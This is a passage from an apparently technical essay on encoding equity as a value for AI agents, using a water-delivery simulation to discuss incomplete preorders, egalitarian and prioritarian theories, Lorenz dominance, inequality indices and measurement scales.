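Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, credit this existence result to Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. Evren and Ok describe the requirements for such representations as "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. The exception matters to anyone who has to store the functions. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) points out that even a total preorder with no exact score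 can be represented by several functions. Leximin on a continuum of water levels therefore has such a representation, but it needs uncountably many functions. If countably many were enough, a designer could rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total would be a one-way score, which leximin doesn't have.

A program with several functions should not simply maximise one of them. For example, the worst-off level gives both A and F a score of 0, so a program that maximises it might choose F, although A is strictly better. Alcantud and colleagues fix this by adding positive multiples of a one-way score to each function. Each adjusted function is then a one-way score itself, so maximising any of them picks an undominated state.

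If the functions are continuous and the states form a connected space, as water levels do, no finite set of adjusted functions can represent an incomplete preorder exactly. Suppose the adjusted functions are the worst-off level minus 0.01 times the gap, and the negative of the gap plus 0.01 times the worst-off level. If one state has a worst-off level 1 litre higher than another and a gap 0.001 litres larger, both functions favour it, but the combined rule leaves the pair unranked. The functions have therefore added a ranking to the rule, though a designer may well be happy with it.

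### Computing the undominated states

With several functions, a program can return all the undominated states instead of one. It goes through the states one at a time and keeps a list of candidates. If some candidate is strictly better than the current state, the program discards the current state. Otherwise it adds the state to the list and removes any candidates that are strictly worse. With n states and k functions, this takes at most n(n−1)/2 comparisons between states, each involving up to k pairs of scores. For 1,000 states that is at most 499,500 comparisons. Running them once takes little time, but the time adds up in a training loop that repeats them millions of times.

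A faster method works when there are two functions. It sorts the states by the first function, from high to low, and breaks ties by the second, also from high to low. It then goes down the list and keeps a state if its second score is higher than that of every state kept so far, or if both its scores equal those of the last state kept. For 1,000 states, the sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.

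Suppose the truck can reach A, B, F, and the earlier state D, in which the smallest village has 100 litres and the others have the same amounts as in A. Sorted by worst-off level, the states are B (150, with a gap of 44), D (100, gap 22), A (0, gap 24) and F (0, gap 48). The program keeps B, and it keeps D because D's gap is smaller than B's. It drops A and F because their gaps are larger than D's.

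The number of undominated states tends to grow with the number of functions. A set of 1,000 states has about 7 undominated ones on average under two unrelated functions, and about 29 under three. A long list may accurately describe what the value implies, but it does not settle where to send the truck, which can only go to one place.

### Do values leave real gaps?

All of this assumes that when a preorder leaves two states unranked, the value really does not rank them. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) calls the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences "by now beyond dispute", but philosophers do dispute whether values themselves have gaps. Much of their disagreement is about how to interpret the premises of the small-improvement argument.

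In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats the small-improvement pattern as the mark of incommensurability. On his account, two options are incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good. Further knowledge would not help to rank them, because no ranking exists. The choice may still matter a great deal, but reason does not determine which option to choose.

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Amartya Sen argues that our idea of inequality combines considerations that can conflict, so a ranking of distributions may be inherently incomplete. He later distinguished tentative gaps in the ranking, which more information or thought might close, from assertive ones, which would remain. A designer cannot tell from the preorder alone which kind of gap an unranked pair represents.

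Ruth Chang agrees that "better", "worse" and "equal" can all fail to apply, but she denies that the options are then incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares Mozart with a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative. She then imagines improving the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Neither is better, and a small improvement to one would not make him better than the other, so they are not equal either. Chang calls this fourth relation parity. The argument's obvious weakness is its resemblance to the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. A program that stores only "at least as good" cannot distinguish parity from incomparability.

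John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that the apparent gaps are vagueness. To apply his argument to the water states, we hold B fixed and raise the smallest village's water in A litre by litre. At 0 litres, many people would say that neither state is more equitable, and by 150 litres they would say that the improved A is. The verdict doesn't seem to change at any particular litre, so the boundary is vague. Just inside that boundary, it is false that B is more equitable, but not false that the improved A is. Broome holds that this asymmetry makes it true that the improved A is more equitable, in which case there was no vagueness there. A real gap would therefore need sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible, so he concludes that throughout the middle zone it is indeterminate which state is more equitable. Other philosophers, including Erik Carlson, reject the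 principle about asymmetry that this argument depends on. The combined rule has a sharp edge at exactly 150 litres only because we defined it that way.

In *The Case for Comparability* (2023), Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further and argue that every comparative expression in natural language, "fairer" included, ranks any two things to which it applies, and that some plainly good inferences depend on this. Suppose one state is fairer than a second, and a third is not fairer than the second. It seems to follow that the first is fairer than the third. If there are gaps, this does not follow. A⁺ is better than A, and B is not better than A, but the combined rule does not rank A⁺ above B. If Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right, every small-improvement argument for a gap has at least one false premise, even if nobody can tell which.

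The dispute matters to a designer mainly because it affects whether the missing ranking is worth looking for. If there is a fact about which of A and B is fairer, more evidence might reveal it, and a score that ranks them can be right or wrong. If there is a real gap, further questions will not reveal a ranking, and any score that ranks A and B adds a ranking that the value does not contain. On Broome's view, different functions can represent different ways of making "equitable" precise, and a ranking is definite when all of them agree on it. A set of functions is therefore a reasonable tool on any of these views, although a disagreement between the functions means something different on each.

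### What a designer can do

The simplest option is to accept the invented rankings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do so in the water simulation and in their 2025 paper, where they assume weak orders although they acknowledge that preferences may be incomplete. Under this assumption, they record each comparison as 1, 0 or 0.5, where 0.5 means that the two options are equally aligned with the value, so there is no code for an unranked pair.

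Their test case uses 3,492 choices between two train routes by 388 travellers in Switzerland. They count a route as more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it is better on only one of these, they assume no preference about comfort and let the model score the two routes freely. This happened in 28% of cases.

When the model had to describe all the travellers with a single set of weights, it put 0.99 of the weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost. Its comfort scores matched every recorded judgement about comfort, and its overall scores matched about 81% of the travellers' choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the 28% of cases in which the comfort judgements did not constrain its predictions. The network that scores comfort also receives each route's price and travel time, so it could use them to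 predict choices in those cases. Travellers may care mostly about comfort, but the perfect match on recorded judgements is not enough to show this, because it leaves out the unranked pairs.

Accepting invented rankings is safer if they rarely change a decision. A designer can check this by running the program with several one-way scores, such as w = 1 and w = 10 in the water case, and comparing its decisions. If the truck makes the same deliveries each time, the choice between those scores made no difference in that test.

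If the decisions do differ, the designer can keep several functions and have the program choose among the undominated states. Choosing at random at every step is risky, because the program could move from A⁺ to B and then from B to A. B is unranked against both, but A is strictly worse than A⁺. The program can prevent this by remembering the states it gave up and refusing any state that is strictly worse than one of them.

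The remaining option is to ask people about the unranked pairs. A one-way score cannot identify these pairs, since their scores can be equal or unequal, so the program needs the preorder itself or a set of functions that represents it. People can also decide ties if it matters which of two equally good states the program picks. An answer about an unranked pair never contradicts the existing judgements. If people decide that B is better than A, this would contradict those judgements only if A were already at least as good as B, in which case the pair would have been ranked. The answer also settles other pairs, because every state at or above B is now better than every state at or below A.

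A truck that moves every hour can't wait for an answer at each step, so the questions have to be asked beforehand and cover many states at once. One such question is how many litres for the worst-off person would make up for an extra litre in the average gap. The answer is w. People may agree only that w lies between 1 and 5. The two functions with w = 1 and w = 5 then represent a more complete preorder than the combined rule. Both functions score B above A, so B ranks above A. B and D remain unranked, because B scores higher with w = 1 and D scores higher with w = 5.

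## Choosing a formula for equity

Asking people for the weight w assumes that equity in a drought depends only on two measures, the worst-off person's water and the average gap. A designer could instead have counted hours of supply, counted villages rather than people, or compared each household's water with what it needs. Adjusting w later can't change what is measured, so the designer has to make these choices before choosing a formula.

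### What people share, and which people count

Scoring equity starts with a list of numbers, one per person, and a decision about what they measure. Litres are easy to read off a state, but 10 extra litres matter far more to someone who has 20 than to someone who has 300. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, instead counts benefits, which may include health, education or length of life, on a scale where each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. He needs this scale to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, because the same amount of a resource usually does a worse-off person more good.

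Litres also don't measure how long the water lasts. In the drought simulation of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, people in the largest village each use 16 litres an hour while they have more than 100 in reserve, and 3.5 after that. People in the smallest village use 4. If everyone starts with 200 litres, the smallest village has enough for 50 hours and the largest for about 32. Whether this difference is inequitable depends on why people in the largest village use more.

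The designer also has to decide who is on the list. In the earlier example, counting villages instead of people reversed a ranking. Parfit asks whether inequality matters between people who have nothing to do with each other. He imagines a world in which nobody has crossed the Atlantic and neither half knows the other exists. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and in another everyone is at 140. Inequality cannot cause envy here or give one half power over the other, so anyone who prefers the second state because it is more equal must think inequality is bad in itself. Someone who objects only to the effects of inequality has a reason to restrict the list to people who are connected, such as the users of one reservoir.

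A semantics function also compares people at a single moment. Two people who take turns at a tap may be unequal in every state, although they get the same amount of water over the day.

### Equal shares and levelling down

The simplest reading of equity is equal shares, but people value equal shares for different reasons. Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think inequality makes an outcome worse, and deontic egalitarians if they think inequality is unjust. Injustice in this sense requires that somebody did wrong in bringing the inequality about, so a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in an inequality that nobody could have prevented.

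This difference affects whether a semantics function can express the value. On the deontic view, two states with identical water levels can differ in equity because of how they came about. No function of the water levels alone can capture that difference, so the state would have to include its history. A designer who computes equity from current levels has adopted something close to the telic view, perhaps without noticing.

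The levelling-down objection is a well-known challenge to the telic view. Suppose a leak drains water from everyone who has more than 10 litres until all have exactly 10. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian has to say that the new state is better in one respect. The objection is that it is not better in any respect. Many egalitarians reply that they also care how well off people are, so they would still judge the leak bad overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be mistaken about which facts count in an outcome's favour.

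Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. The objection relies on the idea that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, which conflicts with other ideals besides equality. For example, many people think it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even when this harms no one.

The objection is stronger against a program that maximises only an equality score than against an egalitarian philosopher. The philosopher can treat equality as one consideration among several, but the program would rate the leak as an improvement overall.

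### Need, a guaranteed minimum and priority

Suppose one person needs 50 litres a day and another, who is ill, needs 100. Equal shares of 75 give the first person 50% more than they need and the second 25% less. Shares proportional to need give them 50 and 100. An inequality index can't be used to decide between the two divisions, because the result depends on which quantity is measured. The Gini index of litres is 0 for equal shares and 0.17 for proportional shares, while the Gini index of litres divided by need is 0.17 for equal shares and 0 for proportional shares.

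The main difficulty with need is measuring it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that people need 50 to 100 litres of water a day for basic purposes, while average use in most European countries is 200 to 300. Use tends to rise with supply, so a designer who infers need from past consumption will favour people who have had plenty of water.

A guaranteed minimum sets one threshold for everyone, which avoids measuring each person's need. Scoring by the number of people who reach the threshold can reward taking water from the worst-off. With a threshold of 100 litres, moving 10 litres from someone who has 40 to someone who has 90 raises the count from zero to one. The sum of the shortfalls does not change, because it is 70 litres before and after the move. The sum of the squared shortfalls rises from 3,700 to 4,900, so a score based on it treats the move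 as a loss. None of these scores depends on how much people have above the threshold. That is an advantage if equity only requires that everyone has enough, but a defect if equity also concerns the gap between someone with 100 litres and someone with 10,000.

Parfit contrasts equality with giving priority to people who are worse off. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what anyone else has. Levelling down, which makes better-off people worse off without helping anyone, is therefore not an improvement in any respect. A score based on this view sums g(x) over everyone, where x is how well off a person is and g rises more and more slowly as x increases.

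One way to give priority to the worse off is to apply a function g to each person's well-being and add the results, with g rising more slowly as well-being increases. How much priority g gives them can change which outcome scores higher. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other could get treatment. In one set of Parfit's figures, the children would be at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, and it still scores higher if g is the square root, by 8.00 to 7.63. With g(x) = −1/x, which gives more priority to the worse off, the city scores slightly higher, by −0.150 to −0.151.

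Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that the worse off get priority even when everyone is well off. A small benefit to the rich could then come before a larger one to the even richer, which seems to have little to do with justice. He would tie priority to compassion, which brings back a threshold.

At the other extreme, the score is the lowest level anyone has. This is maximin, the fairness principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built it into programs that learn by trial and error. Four agents gather berries on a grid and can throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live. It gets an extra reward of 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have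 done so but didn't.

In the scenario where each agent has its own plot and some plots are more fertile than others, the lowest well-being averaged 10.82 days, compared with 7.18 for agents without the extra reward. The Gini index of well-being fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and total well-being rose. The lowest number of berries eaten also rose, from 3.79 to 4.50, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the case for the method looks weaker if equity is measured in berries. Because the comparison agents had no reward for equity, the experiment supports rewarding the minimum over ignoring it but doesn't test maximin against other equity formulas. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) reports that agents combining several ethical principles did better on fairness than agents with a single one, also in a berry-gathering simulation.

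### Equalising transfers and the Lorenz order

The standard test of a formula for equal shares is the transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, inequality falls with every equalising transfer, which moves an amount from one person to someone who has less without making the giver the poorer of the two. Counting people above a threshold fails the test, because moving 10 litres from the person with 40 to the person with 90 raised the count even though it increased inequality.

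In the rest of this section, A, B and C are three ways to share 20 litres among four people, rather than the states of the villages. The amounts in each are listed from lowest to highest.

| Distribution | Poorest person | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 6, 6, 6) | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| B = (3, 3, 7, 7) | 3 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| C = (4, 4, 6, 6) | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

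One distribution Lorenz-dominates another with the same total and the same number of people if, for every k, its poorest k people together have at least as much as the other's poorest k. C dominates both A and B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because the poorest person has more in B but the poorest two together have more in A. The name comes from the economist Max Lorenz, who in 1905 drew a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the population. C's curve never falls below the other two, while the curves of A and B cross.

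Call a score Schur-concave if it stays the same when two people swap amounts and never falls after an equalising transfer. For distributions x and y with equal totals and equal populations, three statements are equivalent:

1. x Lorenz-dominates y.
2. Equalising transfers and swaps can turn y into x.
3. Every Schur-concave score rates x at least as high as y.

Statement 3 follows from statement 2 by the definition of Schur-concave. Statement 1 follows from statement 3 because, for each k, the amount the poorest k people hold is a Schur-concave score, since an equalising transfer can't lower it.

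To get from statement 1 to statement 2, we sort both lists from lowest to highest. We find the first position i at which y has more than x, and the last position j before i at which y has less. We then move water from i to j until y matches x at one of them, and repeat. Dominance guarantees that j always exists, and it still holds after each transfer. Each transfer makes at least one more position match x permanently, so n people need at most n − 1 transfers. Getting from A to C takes one transfer of two litres, and from B to C takes two transfers of one litre each.

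Mathematicians call this relation majorisation, and *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* (2026) credits the core of the theorem to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Anthony Atkinson brought it into the study of inequality in 1970. *Inequality and welfare in market economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) explains that he considered scores that add up the same increasing, strictly concave function of each person's income. For a fixed total, these scores all agree exactly when one Lorenz curve dominates the other. This surprised economists, who had mostly treated the curve as a description. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett extended the result to all Schur-concave scores in 1973. Their extension covers the Gini index, which is not a sum of separate terms for each person.

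The link with the Gini index is easiest to see from the table. If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the amounts held by the poorest one, two and so on up to all n people, and T is the total, then

1 − Gini = [2(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) − T] / (nT).

For A this is (88 − 20)/80 = 0.85. If x strictly dominates y, none of the sums is lower for x and at least one is higher, so x scores higher. If x and y tie, they contain the same amounts held by different people, so they score the same. So 1 − Gini is a one-way representation of the Lorenz order. It is not an exact representation, because 1 − Gini ranks A above B and the Lorenz order does not. For four people with a fixed total, the sums S₁, S₂ and S₃ together represent the order exactly. When totals differ, dividing each sum by T gives an order on shares, and 1 − Gini is also a one-way representation of that order.

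The Lorenz order can also compare rules for sharing. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies rules that guarantee everyone a certain amount and divide the rest in proportion to claims. If two people claim 60 and 180 litres and only 120 are available, purely proportional shares are 30 and 90, and the largest possible guarantee gives them 60 each. Each increase in the guarantee gives a division that Lorenz-dominates the previous one. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) finds that the Lorenz order ranks all the compromises between leaving incomes alone and equalising them, but not all those between leaving incomes alone and redistributing by need.

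### The main indices, and where they disagree

For n people with amounts x₁, …, xₙ and mean μ, the usual indices of inequality are:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Atkinson(ε) = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), for ε > 0 and ε ≠ 1

Theil = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) · ln(xᵢ/μ), counting 0 · ln 0 as 0

The Gini index is the average gap between two people's amounts divided by twice the mean μ, which equals one minus twice the area under the Lorenz curve. The Atkinson index is the share of the total that people could give up without making the outcome worse overall, if they split the rest equally. A larger value of its parameter ε gives more weight to the lowest amounts, and for ε = 1 the index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to μ. The Theil index runs from 0 to ln n, so a designer who wants a score between 0 and 1 has to divide it by ln n before subtracting it from 1. The minimum,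 min(x₁, …, xₙ), can be used as a score without subtraction.

| Measure | A | B | C | More equitable of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Theil | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.020 | A |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 4 | B |

C scores best on every row, as the theorem requires, but the order of A and B depends on the index. For ε = 2, the Atkinson index compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is 4 litres in A and 4.2 in B, so B scores better. The Gini index weights people by rank. The mean multiplied by 1 − Gini is a weighted average of the four amounts, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from the poorest person to the richest. This average is 4.25 litres in A and 4 in B, so A scores better, because its second-poorest person has twice as much as B's.

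*Lorenz curves interpretations of the Bruss-Duerinckx theorem for resource dependent branching processes* (2017) notes that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, at least two sensible indices give opposite rankings, as in this example. Rankings can also differ within a single family of indices. The Atkinson index ranks A above B when its parameter ε is below about 0.7 and B above A when ε is higher.

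When the curves cross, one response is to measure by how much. *Almost Dominance* (2023) develops coefficients for cases in which one curve is above the other almost everywhere. B's curve is above A's only for the poorest third of the population, and that stretch contains a fifth of the area between the curves. The people in that stretch have the least water, so a designer who disregards it and favours A is making a judgement about equity.

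Another response is to argue for one index from axioms. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) derives the Gini ordering from conditions that include weak Lorenz dominance and rules about two ways of mixing Lorenz curves. A designer who accepts these conditions must accept the Gini ordering. But it is hard to see why someone who favours B in the example should accept a rule about mixing curves more readily than the ranking of A above B.

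The Lorenz order is also useful for rejecting new formulas. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) proposes a family of indices based on how sharply the curve bends, with an exponent p. In its counterexample, one curve dominates another but has the higher index when p is above about 1.87. At least one of the equalising transfers that lead from the second distribution to the first must therefore increase the index. A designer can look for such failures by generating random equalising transfers and checking that the equity score never falls.

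The minimum passes this check only weakly. A transfer between two people in the middle of the distribution leaves it unchanged, so it gives the same score to some distributions that the Lorenz order ranks, and it is not a one-way representation of that order. Leximin would break those ties correctly, but no numeric score can represent it when amounts vary continuously.

### Whether people accept the transfer principle

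All of this rests on the transfer principle, and many people reject particular applications of it. In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,028 people in France to compare pairs of income distributions. In their example, four people have 1, 2, 5 and 6 units. Moving one unit from the person with 5 to the person with 2 lowers the Gini index from 0.32 to 0.29, but it also leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest and takes nothing from the richest.

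Participants' judgments agreed with the transfer principle in only 38% of cases. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, since agreement rose to 52% among those who answered four comprehension questions correctly. Agreement was 62% overall, and 67% in that group, for transfers in which everyone poorer than the recipient also gains and everyone richer than the giver also contributes.

Aymeric and Magdalou fitted two kinds of score to each person's answers. One weights people by rank, as the Gini index does, and the other weights amounts, as the Atkinson index does. Weighting by rank fitted better for 70% of people, and the median participant's weights were close to those of the Gini index. But few individuals had weights that fully satisfied the transfer principle. A score of 1 − Gini may therefore be a reasonable summary of a population's views and still misrepresent most of the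 people in it.

### How much everyone has

The Gini, Atkinson and Theil indices are relative, so they stay the same if every amount doubles. For example, 1 − Gini is 1 whether everyone has 10 litres or everyone has 350. The simulation's opening state, which leaves the smallest village without water, scores 0.94. A program that maximises this score would therefore select 10 litres each over the opening state, even though 10 litres is well below the World Health Organization's estimate of basic need.

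If nobody has any water, all three indices divide zero by zero, so the programmer has to choose a score for that state. No choice makes the score continuous, because one drop each scores 1, while one drop for a single person in a large population scores almost 0. When ε is 1 or more, the Atkinson index is 1 and the score is 0 if even one person has nothing. Starting from the opening state, the program would therefore get no credit for helping anyone until every person in the smallest village had some water.

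Anthony Shorrocks responded in 1983 by comparing amounts instead of shares. One distribution has generalised Lorenz dominance over another if, for every k, its poorest k people together have at least as much as the other's poorest k, even when the totals differ. For populations of different sizes, *Posterior Probabilities for Lorenz and Stochastic Dominance of Australian Income Distributions* (2020) gives the equivalent rule, which multiplies each Lorenz curve by its distribution's mean before comparing them. The rule agrees with every Schur-concave score that also rises when anyone gains. It ranks 350 litres each above 10 litres each and never counts levelling down as an improvement. It doesn't rank 10 litres each against the opening state, because the poorest 25 people have more with 10 litres each but the population as a whole has more in the opening state.

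*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) uses the generalised Lorenz order to train systems that decide which items to show to which users. It scores each outcome by a weighted sum of the points on its generalised Lorenz curve, with adjustable weights. Maximising this score selects an outcome that no other outcome dominates under the order.

A score based on generalised Lorenz dominance measures total supply as well as equity. It counts a change from (2, 6, 6, 6) to (2, 6, 6, 100) as an improvement, because one person gains and nobody loses. This suits a designer who wants to measure welfare, but someone who considers the second distribution less equitable needs a measure of inequality. A designer who also scores total supply as a separate value would count it twice.

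Serge-Christophe Kolm questioned relative indices for a different reason. After the French strikes of 1968, wages rose by 13% across the board, and many low-paid workers felt cheated because the rise was worth more to their bosses. A relative index doesn't register any change. Kolm proposed absolute indices, which stay the same when everyone gains or loses the same amount. One family, which economists now call Kolm–Pollak, is

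Kolm(α) = (1/α) · ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(α(μ − xᵢ))], for α > 0.

With α = 1, it gives 1.67 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.43 for C, which agrees with the Atkinson index. The average gap in the earlier villages example is also an absolute index.

For water, the choice between measuring relative and absolute inequality matters from hour to hour as people use their supplies. Suppose two people have 100 and 200 litres and each uses 50. The Gini index rises from 0.17 to 0.25, although the gap between them is still 100 litres. An equity score based on relative inequality would therefore fall throughout a drought, even if nobody treated anyone unequally. The score should fall only if a gap of 100 litres is worse when people have less.

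Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, gives problem cases for both relative and absolute indices. If two people go from having (1, 100) to having (2, 105), relative inequality falls, although the richer person gets five of the six extra units. An absolute index treats two people with one million and two million as just as unequal as two people with nothing and one million. Kolm also described intermediate measures, on which inequality rises if everyone gains the same percentage and falls if everyone gains the same amount.

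Absolute indices are defined when everyone has zero, but they score that case as perfect equality. Like relative indices, they give the same score whether everyone has 10 litres or everyone has 350. To account for how much people have, a designer can subtract an absolute index from the mean or multiply the mean by one minus a relative index. The table shows how each score responds when everyone has some water but the amounts are unequal. The last column covers the case where nobody has any.

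| Score | Equalising transfer | Every amount doubles | Everyone gains a litre | Everyone has zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Gini | rises | same | rises | undefined |
| 1 − Atkinson | rises | same | rises | undefined |
| −Theil | rises | same | rises | undefined |
| −Kolm | rises | falls | same | 0, its best value |
| Minimum | rises or stays the same | doubles | rises by 1 | 0 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | rises | doubles | rises by 1 | 0 |

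A score that combines level and equality must specify how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Parfit shows how hard this is to judge by intuition. He compares a state in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 200 and half at some lower level N, and asks how low N must be before the equal state is better. He thinks we may find this hard to answer for values of N between about 120 and 150. Under any given formula, however, the two states tie at an exact value of N, which is 100 for the mean, 120 for the mean × (1 − Atkinson) with ε = 2, 133 for the mean × (1 − Gini), and 150 for the minimum.

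## Fixing what differences between scores mean

A formula for equity sets both the ranking of states and the distances between their scores, and people who agree on the ranking may have no opinion about the distances. For example, 1 − Gini and its square give all states the same ranking but space their scores differently. As in the earlier examples, this spacing can decide which path has the higher average score.

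Suppose a truck can follow one of two paths, each two hours long. The states on path P score 0.81 and then 0.09, and both states on path Q score 0.42. P has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.42. Now replace every score with its square root. The states keep the same ranking, but P's scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60, while both of Q's become 0.648. Q now has the higher average.

Some comparisons of averages hold under every increasing rescaling of the scores. Suppose two paths have the same length and each path's scores are sorted from lowest to highest. If one path's scores are at least as high in every position, its average is at least as high after any increasing rescaling. If each path is higher in some position, which one has the higher average depends on the rescaling. Q has the better low score and P the better high score, so the order of the states alone doesn't determine which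 has the higher average.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists argued about this problem long before anyone tried to score a program's equity. In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years, its 19 members still disagreed. One held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its cause was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations.

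In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement comes in several forms. He sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing anything the scale records. The simplest of his four types, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three all record an order.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What it adds |
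|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing rescaling | hardness of minerals | which of two things has more |
| Interval | any affine rescaling | temperature in Celsius | how two differences compare |
| Ratio | multiplication by a positive number | length | how many times as much |

A conclusion is valid only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. The claim that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C fails this test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. We can still say that the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C, because the rises in Fahrenheit are 18 and 9 degrees. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* explains the reasoning using lengths.

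Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, so under Stevens's principle, as restated in that 1996 paper, we should use only statistics that don't depend on which unit we choose.

By this test, "twice as equitable" has no meaning when scores only give an order. Take two states with Gini indices of 0.2 and 0.6. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the scale 1 − Gini, on which the states score 0.8 and 0.4, so the first seems twice as equitable. Montes and Sierra use 1 − 2·Gini, on which the states score 0.6 and −0.2, so the first score is no longer twice the second. Both scales rank the states in the same order. Read literally, "directly proportional" therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no promotion.

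A more recent definition, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is weaker because it only requires the alignment function for a single value to order the options. But the paper then computes an agent's overall score from its scores for the separate values, and if that calculation is a weighted sum, the result also depends on the size of the differences between those scores.

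A designer whose scores only rank states could compare medians instead of means. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare the scores 1, 4 and 5 with the scores 2, 3 and 6. The second set has the higher mean, but an order-preserving rescaling that changes the sets to 1, 5 and 6 and 2, 2.1 and 6.1 gives the first set the higher mean. The first set has the higher median under every such rescaling. But for a three-hour path, the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst hour is.

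Stevens didn't want to ban averages of ordinal scores, since he thought they often led to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson go further and object to statistical software that relies on his scale types, which statisticians have disputed since he proposed them. Their objection concerns data analysis, where an average of ranks may reveal a pattern that the analyst can check in other ways. A truck that maximises an average has no such check, because the average defines success.

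### What each operation needs

The table lists common uses of a score and the rescalings that leave the program's choices unchanged.

| Operation | What it needs | Harmless rescalings |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best next state | order | any increasing one |
| Keep states above a threshold | order | any increasing one, if the threshold changes with the scores |
| Accept actions within ε of the best | differences | affine, if ε is multiplied by the same a |
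| Compare averages | differences | affine |
| Compare products of two values' scores | a meaningful zero for each value | multiplying either score by a positive number |
| Compare weighted sums over two values | differences in comparable units | affine, with the same a for both values |

The rows on thresholds and tolerances differ because a threshold marks one point on the scale and a tolerance marks a distance. If we square 1 − Gini, a threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.49 and still admits the same states. But no single tolerance on the squared scale can replace a tolerance of 0.1. That tolerance admits actions scoring as low as 0.84 when the best action scores 0.94, and as low as 0.5 when the best scores 0.6. After squaring, those distances are about 0.18 and 0.11.

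The last two rows require different properties of the scale. Suppose state S scores 0.2 on one value and 0.8 on another, and state T scores 0.4 and 0.5. T has the higher product, by 0.20 to 0.16, but S has the higher sum, by 1.0 to 0.9. Adding 1 to every score on the first value reverses the order of the products, to 0.96 for S and 0.70 for T, but S still has the higher sum. Multiplying every score on the first value by 10 instead reverses the order of the sums, to 2.8 for S and 4.5 for T, but T still has the higher product.

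### Bounds and neutral points

A range from −1 to 1 fixes only the two ends of the scale. The scores 1 − 2·Gini, 1 − 2·Gini² and 1 − 2·√Gini all fall from 1 at perfect equality towards −1 at extreme inequality, and they rank states in the same order. But the neutral score of zero corresponds to a Gini index of 0.5 on the first scale, about 0.71 on the second and 0.25 on the third.

Montes and Sierra chose the first of these formulas because it maps perfect equality to 1 and perfect inequality to −1. As a result, a Gini index of 0.5 is the neutral point, but they give no separate reason to think that a society at that level neither promotes nor opposes equality.

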